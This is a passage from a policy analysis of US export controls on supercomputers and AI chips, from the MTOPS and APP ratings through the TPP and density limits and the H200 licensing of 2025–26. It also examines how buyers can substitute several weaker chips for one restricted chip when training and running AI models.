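Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, both built by the Changsha university, each became the fastest computer in the world. They ran their calculations on American chips, but the university had designed the interconnect, the part that PC clusters lacked. Its engineers had learned how to do this over three decades of building supercomputers, and they could not have gained that skill by buying processors.

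### The denial of 2015 and the Sunway machines

Intel was due to supply more processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 the department added the university and three national supercomputing centres to its list of restricted foreign organisations, saying it believed the Tianhe machines were being used in work on nuclear explosives.

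Sixteen months later China announced Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on Linpack. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed processors, each with 260 cores, and no American ones. Many people took this as proof that the denial had backfired.

The dates again count against the simple claim that the denial of Intel's chips led China to develop its own processors. TaihuLight was announced less than two years after the Commerce Department first notified Intel, and a new processor of this kind usually takes longer than that to design, make and install. Its predecessor, Sunway BlueLight, had entered the Top500 list in 2011 with an earlier Chinese processor, when Chinese centres could still buy Intel's chips freely enough to build Tianhe-2. China was therefore developing its own processors before the denial, probably in part because its officials expected one. The threat of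 restrictions can encourage a country to develop substitutes before the restrictions begin, which makes the effect of the threat very hard to date.

TaihuLight was also a less complete substitute than one would expect from its Linpack speed. Its processors had fast arithmetic but slow memory. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more than Linpack on moving data, TaihuLight initially reached about 0.37 petaflops (a petaflops is 1,000 teraflops), compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2.

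The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is better evidence of what the denial did. The university had planned to use new Intel parts to raise the machine's peak to about 100 petaflops in 2015. Instead, it kept the original Intel main processors and replaced Intel's accelerator chips with its own, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine entered the Top500 list in 2018 at 61 petaflops on Linpack. The university had presented the new chip publicly in July 2015, so its engineers must have started on it before the February listing. The denial seems to have delayed the upgrade by two or three years and led the university to use a Chinese chip where it would otherwise have used Intel's.

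In both countries, the institutions that the United States singled out for restrictions relied most on domestic machines, while others kept buying American ones. India's nuclear laboratory built ANUPAM while the weather centre ran its Cray. After 2015, most Chinese computers on the Top500 list outside the restricted institutions still had Intel processors. Because these users were in the same country at the same time, the difference between them is some evidence that restrictions encourage users to replace American computers with domestic ones. It is not conclusive, since weapons laboratories often prefer home-built equipment for secrecy, even when they are allowed to buy foreign machines.

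Case histories can rule out a cause that came too late, as with India's second Cray, and they can show what people said they were trying to do, but not what India would have built if the first Cray had arrived in 1986 without conditions. They also probably make substitution look more common than it is, because journalists and researchers are more likely to write about a country that builds a supercomputer after a refusal than about one that gives up.

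## Expert reviews of alternatives to a limit on each machine

By 2000 the American rules on computer exports had two problems. The MTOPS rating poorly measured what a computer could do, and a limit on each computer did not restrict how many a buyer joined together. Over the next few years engineers and officials considered many replacements, most of which would have changed the rating but not restricted clusters.

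### The faults of the rating

In December 1997, specialists found that a computer's performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two. According to GAO, they still considered the rating effective for a single processing element and wanted only modest changes for systems that combined several. But they thought the errors might soon grow, and advised officials to reconsider any measure every two years.

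By 2000 officials and manufacturers had become much more critical of the rating. They told GAO that it left out delays in fetching data from memory, how fast data moved inside the computer, and how the processors were connected. The Commerce Department's advisory committee on information systems warned that the rules would therefore treat equally capable computers differently.

A twofold error in a computer's rating was small compared with the changes in the thresholds. In 2000 alone, the Clinton administration announced increases in the limit for military buyers in countries such as China from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS. A more accurate rating would have been fairer to manufacturers but would not have stopped anyone from building a cluster.

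### Other ways to limit a single machine

GAO's December 2000 report lists twelve ideas for improving or replacing the controls, along with objections from the experts it consulted. GAO did not judge whether any of the ideas would work.

The simplest idea was to count processors. A computer with eight or more, for example, might need a licence for export to a Tier 3 country regardless of the processors' speed, so the government would not have to change the rule whenever chips improved. Members of the advisory committee objected that a count was no more accurate than MTOPS and that engineers did not agree on what a processor was. They also thought very fast single processors would need special treatment. Officials already used processor counts in a similar way when they based the 1999 and 2000 thresholds on computers with four or eight of the latest chips. A fixed count would have made such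 updates automatic, but it would also have exempted faster computers every year without anyone considering their military uses.

The committee also studied the Linpack benchmark, which tests real work and so avoids some faults of a theoretical rating. But the result changes with the operating system, and the exporter may not know which one the customer uses. Industry representatives doubted that companies would ever agree on a benchmark, and said that designers could get around any that the government chose. The committee rejected a ratio based on power consumption and cabinet size because two equally fast computers in different cabinets could get different scores.

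Sandia National Laboratories proposed tying the threshold to sales. Every six months, the Commerce Department would determine which American microprocessors had entered mass production and set the threshold at a multiple of one chip's performance. A company would first have to sell perhaps 100 or 500 of a new computer in the United States, and maybe in allied countries, before it could export the model more widely. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable or that the government could keep up with the market. One official objected that the method did not take national security into account. But the proposal would have prevented officials from basing thresholds on machines that companies only planned to make. Officials could not have used the 32-processor Itanium server, for instance, to justify the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, because almost nobody was selling one.

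Other experts wanted to require a licence for any computer fast enough to enter the Top500 list, or to reach its 250th or 100th place. The limit would then rise with the technology, and anyone could check the underlying test. GAO reports no objection to this idea. However, the Avalon cluster, which was built from uncontrolled PCs, ranked 113th in November 1998, so a buyer could have assembled a computer that exceeded a limit set at the 250th or 500th place.

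GAO also lists the 1998 Stanford study's idea of rating each computer by its largest possible configuration. Critics pointed out that owners could still install faster processors when the next generation appeared.

### Options that took clusters into account

GAO noted that most of the twelve ideas did not address clusters. The table shows how each would have affected them.

| Option | Effect on clusters of uncontrolled computers |
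|---|---|
| Processor count, power ratio, Linpack, sales index or Top500 index | None |
| Largest possible configuration | None, since owners can link computers after delivery |
| Tagging and remote monitoring | None, unless every computer in the cluster has a tag |
| Threshold at the level of clusters | Accepts them and releases single machines with the same rating |
| Control of interconnects | Tries to stop buyers from building them |
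| Control by memory bandwidth | Accepts them and limits machines they cannot replace |
| Control of software | Denies their owners some of the programs they might run |
| Military countermeasures | Accepts them and prepares for the weapons they help to design |

The most direct approach would have been to require licences for interconnects, the switches and interface cards that join computers. But factories in many countries made this equipment cheaply, and the experts thought controlling it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. It would have required binding agreements with every supplier country. Companies thought only some of the most advanced links could be controlled, since those had proprietary designs and customers needed the maker's support to use them.

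Lawrence Livermore's analysts described the opposite approach of raising the threshold to the level of a good cluster, then 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. The Clinton administration did roughly this when it chose 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001. Stephen Lord of GAO explained the number at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), saying that the Defense Department had projected what Tier 3 countries could achieve with clusters by the end of 2001. GAO had not examined the department's assumptions in detail.

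Critics of this approach asked how anyone would choose the level, and there is no good answer, because a cluster has no maximum size. The approach would also end export controls on the powerful single machines that Goodman and his colleagues wanted to keep controlled in 1995.

The director of the Defense Department's computer modernization program suggested avoiding this problem by rating computers by how fast data moved between the processors and main memory, and perhaps by the number of processors. This measure would separate ordinary machines from the vector supercomputers of Cray and the Japanese companies NEC and Fujitsu. Industry experts put the market for such supercomputers at about 300 a year, so manufacturers could probably keep track of them. The department was still reviewing the idea and gave GAO no further details.

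Tagging would have put a device on each exported computer to monitor it and report to the United States. Proposals to check the location of AI chips have revived the idea. Officials pointed out that tagging needed the customer's cooperation, that an owner left alone with the device could tamper with it, and that legitimate customers might buy elsewhere to protect their privacy. Even a working device could not have shown what the computer was being used for.

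Software controls had more support in the Pentagon. Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) describes a Defense Department report of 2 February 2001, which concluded that by late 1999 buyers could easily get around MTOPS controls. The report recommended abandoning those controls and protecting the software written for national security work. Officials were beginning to study programs that would run on only one type of machine, or destroy themselves if anyone tampered with them.

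Most of the people GAO interviewed doubted that software controls would add much. Controllable software was already classified, under export controls or a trade secret, and the rest, including Linux, was free to download or widely sold. The modernization director disagreed in part, because several commercial programs stopped working unless the vendor supplied a new key each year. Susan Westin of GAO told the senators in March 2001 that the government had not yet identified or developed the new software controls its policy would depend on. Software is also harder to contain than hardware in one respect, since a single leaked copy can supply any number of users.

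At the same hearing, Senator Robert Bennett described a case in which no computer would cross a border. Juno Online Services, an internet company, had announced that its subscribers' idle PCs might together form the world's fastest supercomputer, and it planned to use them for large calculations. Such a system would have suited brute-force code-breaking. Bennett wondered whether Saddam Hussein could connect to one from Iraq.

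The last option was military countermeasures. Assuming that adversaries would get the computing power anyway, the Defense Department would work out how to defeat the resulting weapons. Congress had already ordered an annual report on sensitive exports and possible countermeasures, but did not require it to assess computers that could be exported without a licence, the kind people used to build clusters.

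### Two panels recommend fewer controls

A year before GAO's report, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon concluded that the United States could not keep computing power from its rivals. The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Globalization and Security* (1999) pointed out that Intel alone had more than 50,000 authorised dealers and that instructions for building a cluster were available online. It thought the government might still be able to control the most advanced single machines, but said that "high-performance computing is not" controllable. It put the performance of clusters at 4,000 to 100,000 MTOPS. The upper figure is well above the 70,000 that Livermore had confirmed, and the task force gave no example of a cluster that fast.

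The task force wanted the Defense Department to keep a short, regularly revised list of essential military capabilities. The department would protect a technology only if the United States alone possessed it and one of those capabilities depended on it. The task force thought export controls would at most give American research time to move ahead.

The task force also argued that strict controls would weaken the companies on which that research relied, since computer and satellite makers earned 50 to 60 percent of their revenue abroad. That figure covers all foreign customers, and Tier 3 countries accounted for only a small share of computer exports. Its stronger argument was that if American companies could not sell to China, rivals from Taiwan, Korea, Japan or Europe could grow there and then compete everywhere else.

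In June 2001, a 28-member commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, went further. The co-chairs named by CSIS (2000) included James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, and James Woolsey, a former CIA director. *Computer Exports and National Security*, the commission's report by Owens, Schlesinger and Woolsey, called for an end to Cold War export controls and for stronger controls related to weapons proliferation. According to Washington Technology's *Study*, the commission wanted to remove all export controls on computer hardware and protect military software and databases through munitions controls and other means. It also wanted the Pentagon to start five quick programs to bring commercial computing into military use.

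John Hamre, the president of CSIS, argued that nobody could design an advanced fighter with commercial software. As deputy secretary of defense, he had helped present the 1999 thresholds. Bennett recalled him testifying that he had once firmly opposed such exports. Hamre had changed his mind because foreign manufacturers might overtake American ones and leave the Pentagon dependent on foreign suppliers.

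Thompson and Senator John Warner wrote a dissent that CSIS printed with the report. They agreed that the armed forces should adopt new technology faster, but thought that ending hardware controls would give other countries "the means to catch up". Both sides accepted that controls could not work forever, but they disagreed about whether the delay that controls still caused justified keeping them. Nobody had measured how long that delay was.

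### What happened to GAO's recommendations

GAO had recommended in 2000 that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to assess the costs, benefits and technical feasibility of each option. It also wanted the Defense Department to determine what countermeasures were necessary. The Energy Department supported the panel. The Commerce and Defense Departments said they were already reviewing these questions but provided no evidence when GAO asked for it.

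The Commerce Department also pointed to the CSIS commission, which was then at work. GAO replied that the commission's task was to design a new international agreement on militarily useful technology, and that it would not test each option. The published recommendations did not test each option either, because they were based on the view that hardware controls should end.

GAO suggested that Congress require both studies. When Westin argued for them again in March 2001, Thompson said that the country was "still flying blind" about the effects of its export policy. Congress did not act, and GAO later closed the matter as not implemented.

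### Adjusted peak performance

The government eventually replaced the rating. In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments studied their own computing needs and ran benchmark tests as part of a wider review of hardware controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the review found that one class of computers, high-end machines with proprietary designs that manufacturers built to order, was still controllable. These included vector supercomputers and some clusters with proprietary technology.

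CTP was bad at identifying these machines. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly to handle video and sound, so it could overstate their value for scientific work by a factor of two. It arguably also understated the performance of vector machines.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), took effect in April 2006. It counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

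APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in teraflops, and W is its weight, 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The formula has no discount for additional processors, so it is much easier to calculate than CTP.

A licence threshold of 0.75 WT replaced the old one of 190,000 MTOPS. Vector machines reach the new threshold at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops, and non-vector machines reach it at 2.5 teraflops. Under the old formula, machines with those peaks whose processors shared memory would have scored roughly 625,000 and 1.9 million MTOPS, respectively. The change therefore loosened the limit for both types, but much more for non-vector machines.

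The bureau calls the lower weight a rough approximation, based on a range of programs. In Richard Games's 2001 survey, the vector machines' advantage in efficiency ranged from none to at least fivefold, depending on the program, so no single pair of weights could be right for all of them.

Officials had considered some of the same alternatives as GAO's experts, including a processor count and formulas with terms for memory or interconnect bandwidth. They rejected these alternatives because the terms were hard to define or because manufacturers would have had to reveal more confidential data. APP therefore still does not measure the links between processors, which was one of critics' main objections to CTP. It uses the type of processor as a substitute, which works only as long as the most valuable machines have vector processors.

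The bureau acknowledged that the new threshold took account of Chinese clusters already on the Top500 list. The Dawning 4000A, built with AMD processors, had reached 8.1 teraflops on Linpack in 2004. Its peak speed must have been at least that high, so its APP was at least 2.4 WT, more than three times the threshold. The limit could not keep that much computing power from China, but it could still block special-order machines suited to tasks that clusters handled badly.

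The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to 0.75 WT in December 2005, which ended the gap between the American threshold and theirs. The United States kept a stricter limit on the technology and source code needed to develop or produce computers. Without an individual licence, companies could send Tier 3 countries computers of up to 0.75 WT, but they could send the technology and source code only for computers of up to 0.1 WT. The Wassenaar members had chosen the lower figure to limit the production of vector machines with several processor boards.

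## Rule texts: how current per-chip limits treat aggregation

American export rules still contain the weighted-teraflops limit of 2006, but it counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, and developers train and run AI models mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The government needed a different measure to restrict China's access to AI accelerators, the chips designed for this shorter arithmetic. Since October 2022, its main limits have applied to each chip separately. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, issues the rules.

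### The test of October 2022

Under the October 2022 rule, a company needed a licence to sell a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The second condition addressed aggregation. Developers train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, and a chip with slow links is less useful in such a group. BIS was in effect trying to control interconnects, which the experts GAO consulted in 2000 had thought close to impossible. This time the limit applied to the connections on the accelerator itself, which very few companies could make, not to switches and cables.

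Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, had a chip just above both limits. Its A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, compared with the limit of 4,800, and its links carry 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the same change to its next model, the H100, to make the H800.

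### TPP and performance density

BIS rewrote the test a year later. It had concluded that chips like the A800 could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, so it stopped using the transfer rate between chips. In the rule that made the change, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS tells one commenter that the transfer rate stays in the test, but the new control text leaves it out.

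The new rating is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the bit length that gives the highest result. Nvidia often advertises twice the speed that counts under the rule, because its figures include the gain from a shortcut that skips zeros.

TPP alone would leave an obvious way round the limit. A company could divide a restricted chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and the customer could join them again. BIS gave this as its reason for adding a second measure:

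Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Dividing a chip reduces its TPP but not its density. The table shows how the rule treated sales of data-centre chips to China when it took effect in November 2023.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which could require a licence |
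| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which could require a licence |
| Anything lower | – | No licence under the chip limits |

The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. Its TPP and density are both more than three times the limits. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the same TPP for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but faster memory.

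Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new rule. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, only 32 below the level at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. It is as large as the H100, so its density is 2.9, also just under the density limit.

By TPP, a buyer needs 15,832 ÷ 2,368 = 6.7 H20s, or seven whole chips, to match one H100. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, puts the ratio at six. These figures compare only peak arithmetic. They don't account for how well the joined chips would work together, or for memory, in which the H20 is slightly better than the H100.

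The density limit makes combining chips more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,368 falls outside the limits only if its area is more than 740 square millimetres, which is close to the largest chip that factories can print. Seven H20s therefore use seven times as much silicon as the H100 they replace.

The limits also exempt chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density. If a company divided an H100 into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,979 and the original density, and would still need a licence. If it divided the H100 into ten, each would have a TPP of 1,583, and none would need a licence under the chip limits. The rule's wording doesn't prevent this, although nobody sells an H100 divided this way and each chip would need its own memory and links.

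Gaming cards are another gap, because the density test applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia reduced the performance of one of its fastest gaming cards to just under 4,800 TPP and sold it in China as the RTX 4090 D. Four of these cards have a higher combined TPP than one H100, though they lack fast links to each other.

### What the rules add up

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded to a commenter who asked whether the limit on chips or the older limit on whole machines applied to a computer bound for China. The bureau said both could apply. The chip limits depend on "the performance of a single chip", while the older limit, which was about to rise from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, uses a formula that measures performance across several chips.

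A computer that contains a restricted chip is restricted too. Another commenter asked for an exception for ordinary equipment with only one such chip. BIS refused because exporters could evade the rule by building chips into larger products. BIS also said that even putting a card into a slot could count as developing or producing a restricted computer.

But the chip limits don't count the combined performance of separate chips. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than that of an H100, yet it contains no restricted chip. The old MTOPS formula would have added up the eight chips. The current rules still add up processors, but with a measure that largely ignores AI arithmetic. TPP, which does measure AI arithmetic, is calculated separately for each chip.

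### The supercomputer rule

Since October 2022 BIS has also had a rule on the finished system. A company needs a licence to supply even ordinary computer parts if it knows they are for a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of 400 large equipment racks.

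This is much closer to a limit on clusters than anything the government adopted in the 1990s. BIS said in 2023 that it meant thousands of processor cores working together in one place over a fast interconnect, "such as Infiniband or Ethernet". Most Beowulf clusters, which the 1990s rules left unrated, used Ethernet. Computers working together over long distances through the internet still don't count.

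At Nvidia's published speeds, about 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit limit. The H20 does very little 64-bit arithmetic, but about 4,550 of them reach the 32-bit limit. An owner could avoid the definition by spreading the machines out, with fewer than 12 H20s in each rack's share of the space. AI servers usually hold eight chips each, so each share would have only one full server, and most of the hall would be empty.

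The rule's main weakness is that the exporter has to know what the customer is building. One commenter warned BIS that a Chinese site could be below the limit when it bought its equipment and later expand quietly with parts from other suppliers. BIS replied that it did not expect exporters to collect statements from every computer user in China, only to pay attention to what they learned in the normal course of business. BIS also said it would keep adding supercomputer sites to its list of restricted organisations. For unlisted sites, the rule depends on sellers who have little reason to look closely.

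There is a dispute over whether Chinese companies have already broken the rule. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the Chinese internet company Tencent had very likely broken it by installing H20s in a facility where it trained a large model. The institute thought the computer that the AI company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model was probably also in breach.

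The accusation against DeepSeek is hard to confirm from published figures. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, each with a peak of 67 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic. Together they reach 137 petaflops, below the limit of 200. The site would need about a thousand more of these chips in the same space to count as a supercomputer under the rule, unless officials also counted the chip's faster, less precise formats as 32-bit arithmetic. Whether Tencent's site qualifies depends on whether it had about 4,550 H20s close enough together, which outsiders can only estimate.

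### From the H20 to the H200

The American government restricted the H20 itself over the same concern, saying that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In April 2025 Nvidia told its shareholders that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with equally fast memory or links. The government imposed this requirement by letter, so anyone who read only the published limits would still have thought the H20 needed no licence. In August the government began to grant licences, and President Trump said that Nvidia would pay it 15 percent of the revenue.

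Trump went much further that December. On the 8th, according to JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' notes to clients, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD the similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. The H200's TPP is more than three times the limit of 4,800.

The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, kept that limit but changed how officials review applications to BIS. They now decide case by case, instead of normally refusing, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Introl gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, just under the new threshold.

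When officials raised the thresholds in the 1990s, they argued that nobody could control the computers they were releasing. BIS made no such argument about the H200. It wrote that the change would secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and that its conditions should keep China's computing power from exceeding that of the United States. These are the main conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips because of the sales to China.
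- A laboratory in the United States, independent of the companies involved, must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must not be a military user, and must prevent such users from reaching the chips remotely.
- The combined TPP sent to China and Macau must be no more than half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.

The last condition limits total quantity, the first such limit for China in the chip rules. For each product, the limit is half the number American customers have bought since it first went on sale, so it rises with American sales. If they have bought a million H200s, Nvidia may apply to send half a million to China. AMD has a separate allowance for the MI325X. The condition does not limit how many chips one Chinese buyer may combine.

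BIS also changed the section of its regulations that contains the supercomputer rule, so that applications for these chips get case-by-case review under that section. Without that change, the older rule could have prevented much of what the new policy was meant to allow, since about 1,500 H200s are enough to make a supercomputer.

The published terms show what BIS intended and which sales it covered, but they are a poor guide to how many chips reached China. House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) list approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, all marked "Approved, not shipped." In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful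 H200 AI chips* (2026).

Part of the reason was that the Chinese government required its own import licences. The first deliveries under those licences went to Tencent and the internet company ByteDance in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If so, American practice differed from the published rule, under which officials still normally refuse sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China.

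Case-by-case review also depends on the people who carry it out. According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four Chinese companies highlighted by the House committee are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes are backed by the Chinese military. The January rule excludes military users as BIS defines them and doesn't mention the Pentagon's list, so a company on that list can still qualify.

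### Memory chips and the diffusion framework

In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor in an AI accelerator. A stack needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area, as it did for every stack then in production. The limit applies to memory sold separately, so it mainly affects Chinese companies that want to build their own accelerators. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which contained such memory.

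A month later, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and given most countries a total allowance of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to some 50,000 H100s. This would have limited the total computing power a country could assemble, which per-chip limits cannot do.

The rule never operated. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026. The withdrawal left one important part in place, the worldwide application of American controls to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

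### Renting the chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without owning them by renting time on a data centre in another country over the internet. An alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the legal position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power in this way was not an export. A commenter on the October 2022 rule pointed out that remote access could defeat the limit on supercomputers. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern, but it issued its rule on remote access three years later.

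*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the regulation that ended the diffusion framework, also requires a licence to supply restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it starts to serve such customers later. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt.

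According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total across all the restricted chips that serve these customers, in one data centre or in several that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. The January rule adds up the TPP of all the chips of one product sent to China, whereas this one adds up TPP where customers use the chips.

| Rule | What counts towards the limit | Limit | H200s needed | H20s needed |
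|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits | One chip | 4,800 TPP | 1 | Below the limits |
| Supercomputer rule | A system within 41,600 cubic feet | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits | About 1,500 | About 4,550 |
| Remote access rule | Restricted chips serving Chinese companies in one data centre or linked ones | More than 12 million TPP | 758 | Not covered |

The remote access limit is fairly low. If the allowance of 100,000 H200s per company is correct, one Chinese buyer may have permission for more than 130 times as much computing power as a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. But the new rule uses the per-chip limits to define what it covers, so a data centre full of H20s needs no licence under it. A Chinese company could also apparently rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators, since no operator would exceed 12 million TPP alone. The 7,000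 chips would be useful for running AI models, but much less so for training a single large one, because they would be in ten separate places.

The November rule also requires licences to send restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' sites in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

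## Engineering evidence: joining weaker chips for AI work

A limit on each AI chip restricts buyers only if replacing one restricted chip with several permitted ones is expensive. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls do not themselves provide a way to prevent this substitution. Much of the engineering already exists, because even developers who can buy the best chips have to join thousands of them to train a large model. The same methods work on weaker chips, but a buyer needs more of them, and how much the extra chips help depends on how developers divide the work among them.

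### How developers split a training run

A large AI model contains billions of parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In each of many thousands of training steps, the chips process a batch of examples, measure the model's errors, calculate a gradient (the direction in which to change each parameter) and adjust the parameters slightly. With the most common method, the chips store about 16 bytes per parameter during training. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of an H100.

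In data parallelism, every worker (a chip or a group of chips) has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. After each step the workers average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters, 16-bit gradients take up 20 gigabytes, and each worker typically has to send about twice that. Sending it takes 0.8 seconds over a data-centre link of 50 gigabytes a second, and 320 seconds over an internet connection of one gigabit a second. If the calculation for each step takes ten seconds, the chips are busy 93 percent of the time with the fast link and 3 percent with the slow one.

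A faster network doesn't remove every limit on data parallelism. Each additional worker either makes the batch larger or leaves fewer examples for the others, and beyond a certain size a larger batch hardly speeds up learning.

In pipeline parallelism, each worker holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next worker, as on an assembly line. Little data travels between them, but workers at the end of the line wait at the start of each step, and those at the beginning finish early. If there are p workers in the line and developers divide the batch into m parts, the share of time lost is

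idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 8 workers and 32 parts, the loss is 18 percent. A buyer who replaced each chip with about seven weaker ones and simply lengthened the line to 54 workers would lose 62 percent.

In tensor parallelism, several chips share the calculation inside each layer. They usually combine their partial results four times per layer, twice on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back. An 80-layer model therefore needs 320 of these exchanges for each part of the batch, and the chips often can't continue until an exchange is complete.

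Many recent models also contain "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the text. Expert parallelism puts them on different chips, which must then exchange data in every layer that has experts. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, explain that ordinary links between servers are adequate for data and pipeline parallelism but poorly suited to tensor and expert parallelism. Many developers therefore keep those two inside one server, which usually has eight chips.

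| Method | What each worker holds | What it sends | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model | Gradients, once per step | High bandwidth; delay matters little |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results at the end of its layers | Moderate bandwidth |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | Partial results, several times per layer | Very high bandwidth and short delay |
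| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Data for other experts, in many layers | High bandwidth and short delay |

Weaker chips make these exchanges more common. Seven H20s have to communicate to do a calculation that one H100 can do internally. The H20's links are as fast as the H100's, which helps a lot inside a server but not between servers.

Good software can reduce the need for fast links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s despite their slower links. Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism and arranged the work so that the chips exchanged data while computing. This supports the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 decision to drop link speed from its test.

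### Running a trained model

A trained model answers a request in two stages. In the prefill stage, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the decode stage they produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token they have to read the parameters they use from memory again. For a single user, the time per token is at least

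t = bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth

If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, a chip must read 70 gigabytes from memory to produce each token for a single user. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs at least 21 milliseconds per token. An H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and needs at least 17.5 milliseconds, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because it can produce a token for each of them after reading the parameters once. The H20 is still far more useful for running models than one would expect from its TPP.

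Requests from different users are independent, so an operator can run hundreds of copies of a model on separate groups of chips. The groups need not communicate, just as the PCs in a cluster could search for a code key separately. Each group must have enough memory to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's R1 model require at least nine H100s, or 28 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each.

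In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors could use this difference between training and running a model. They describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could serve text to users but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

### CloudMatrix 384

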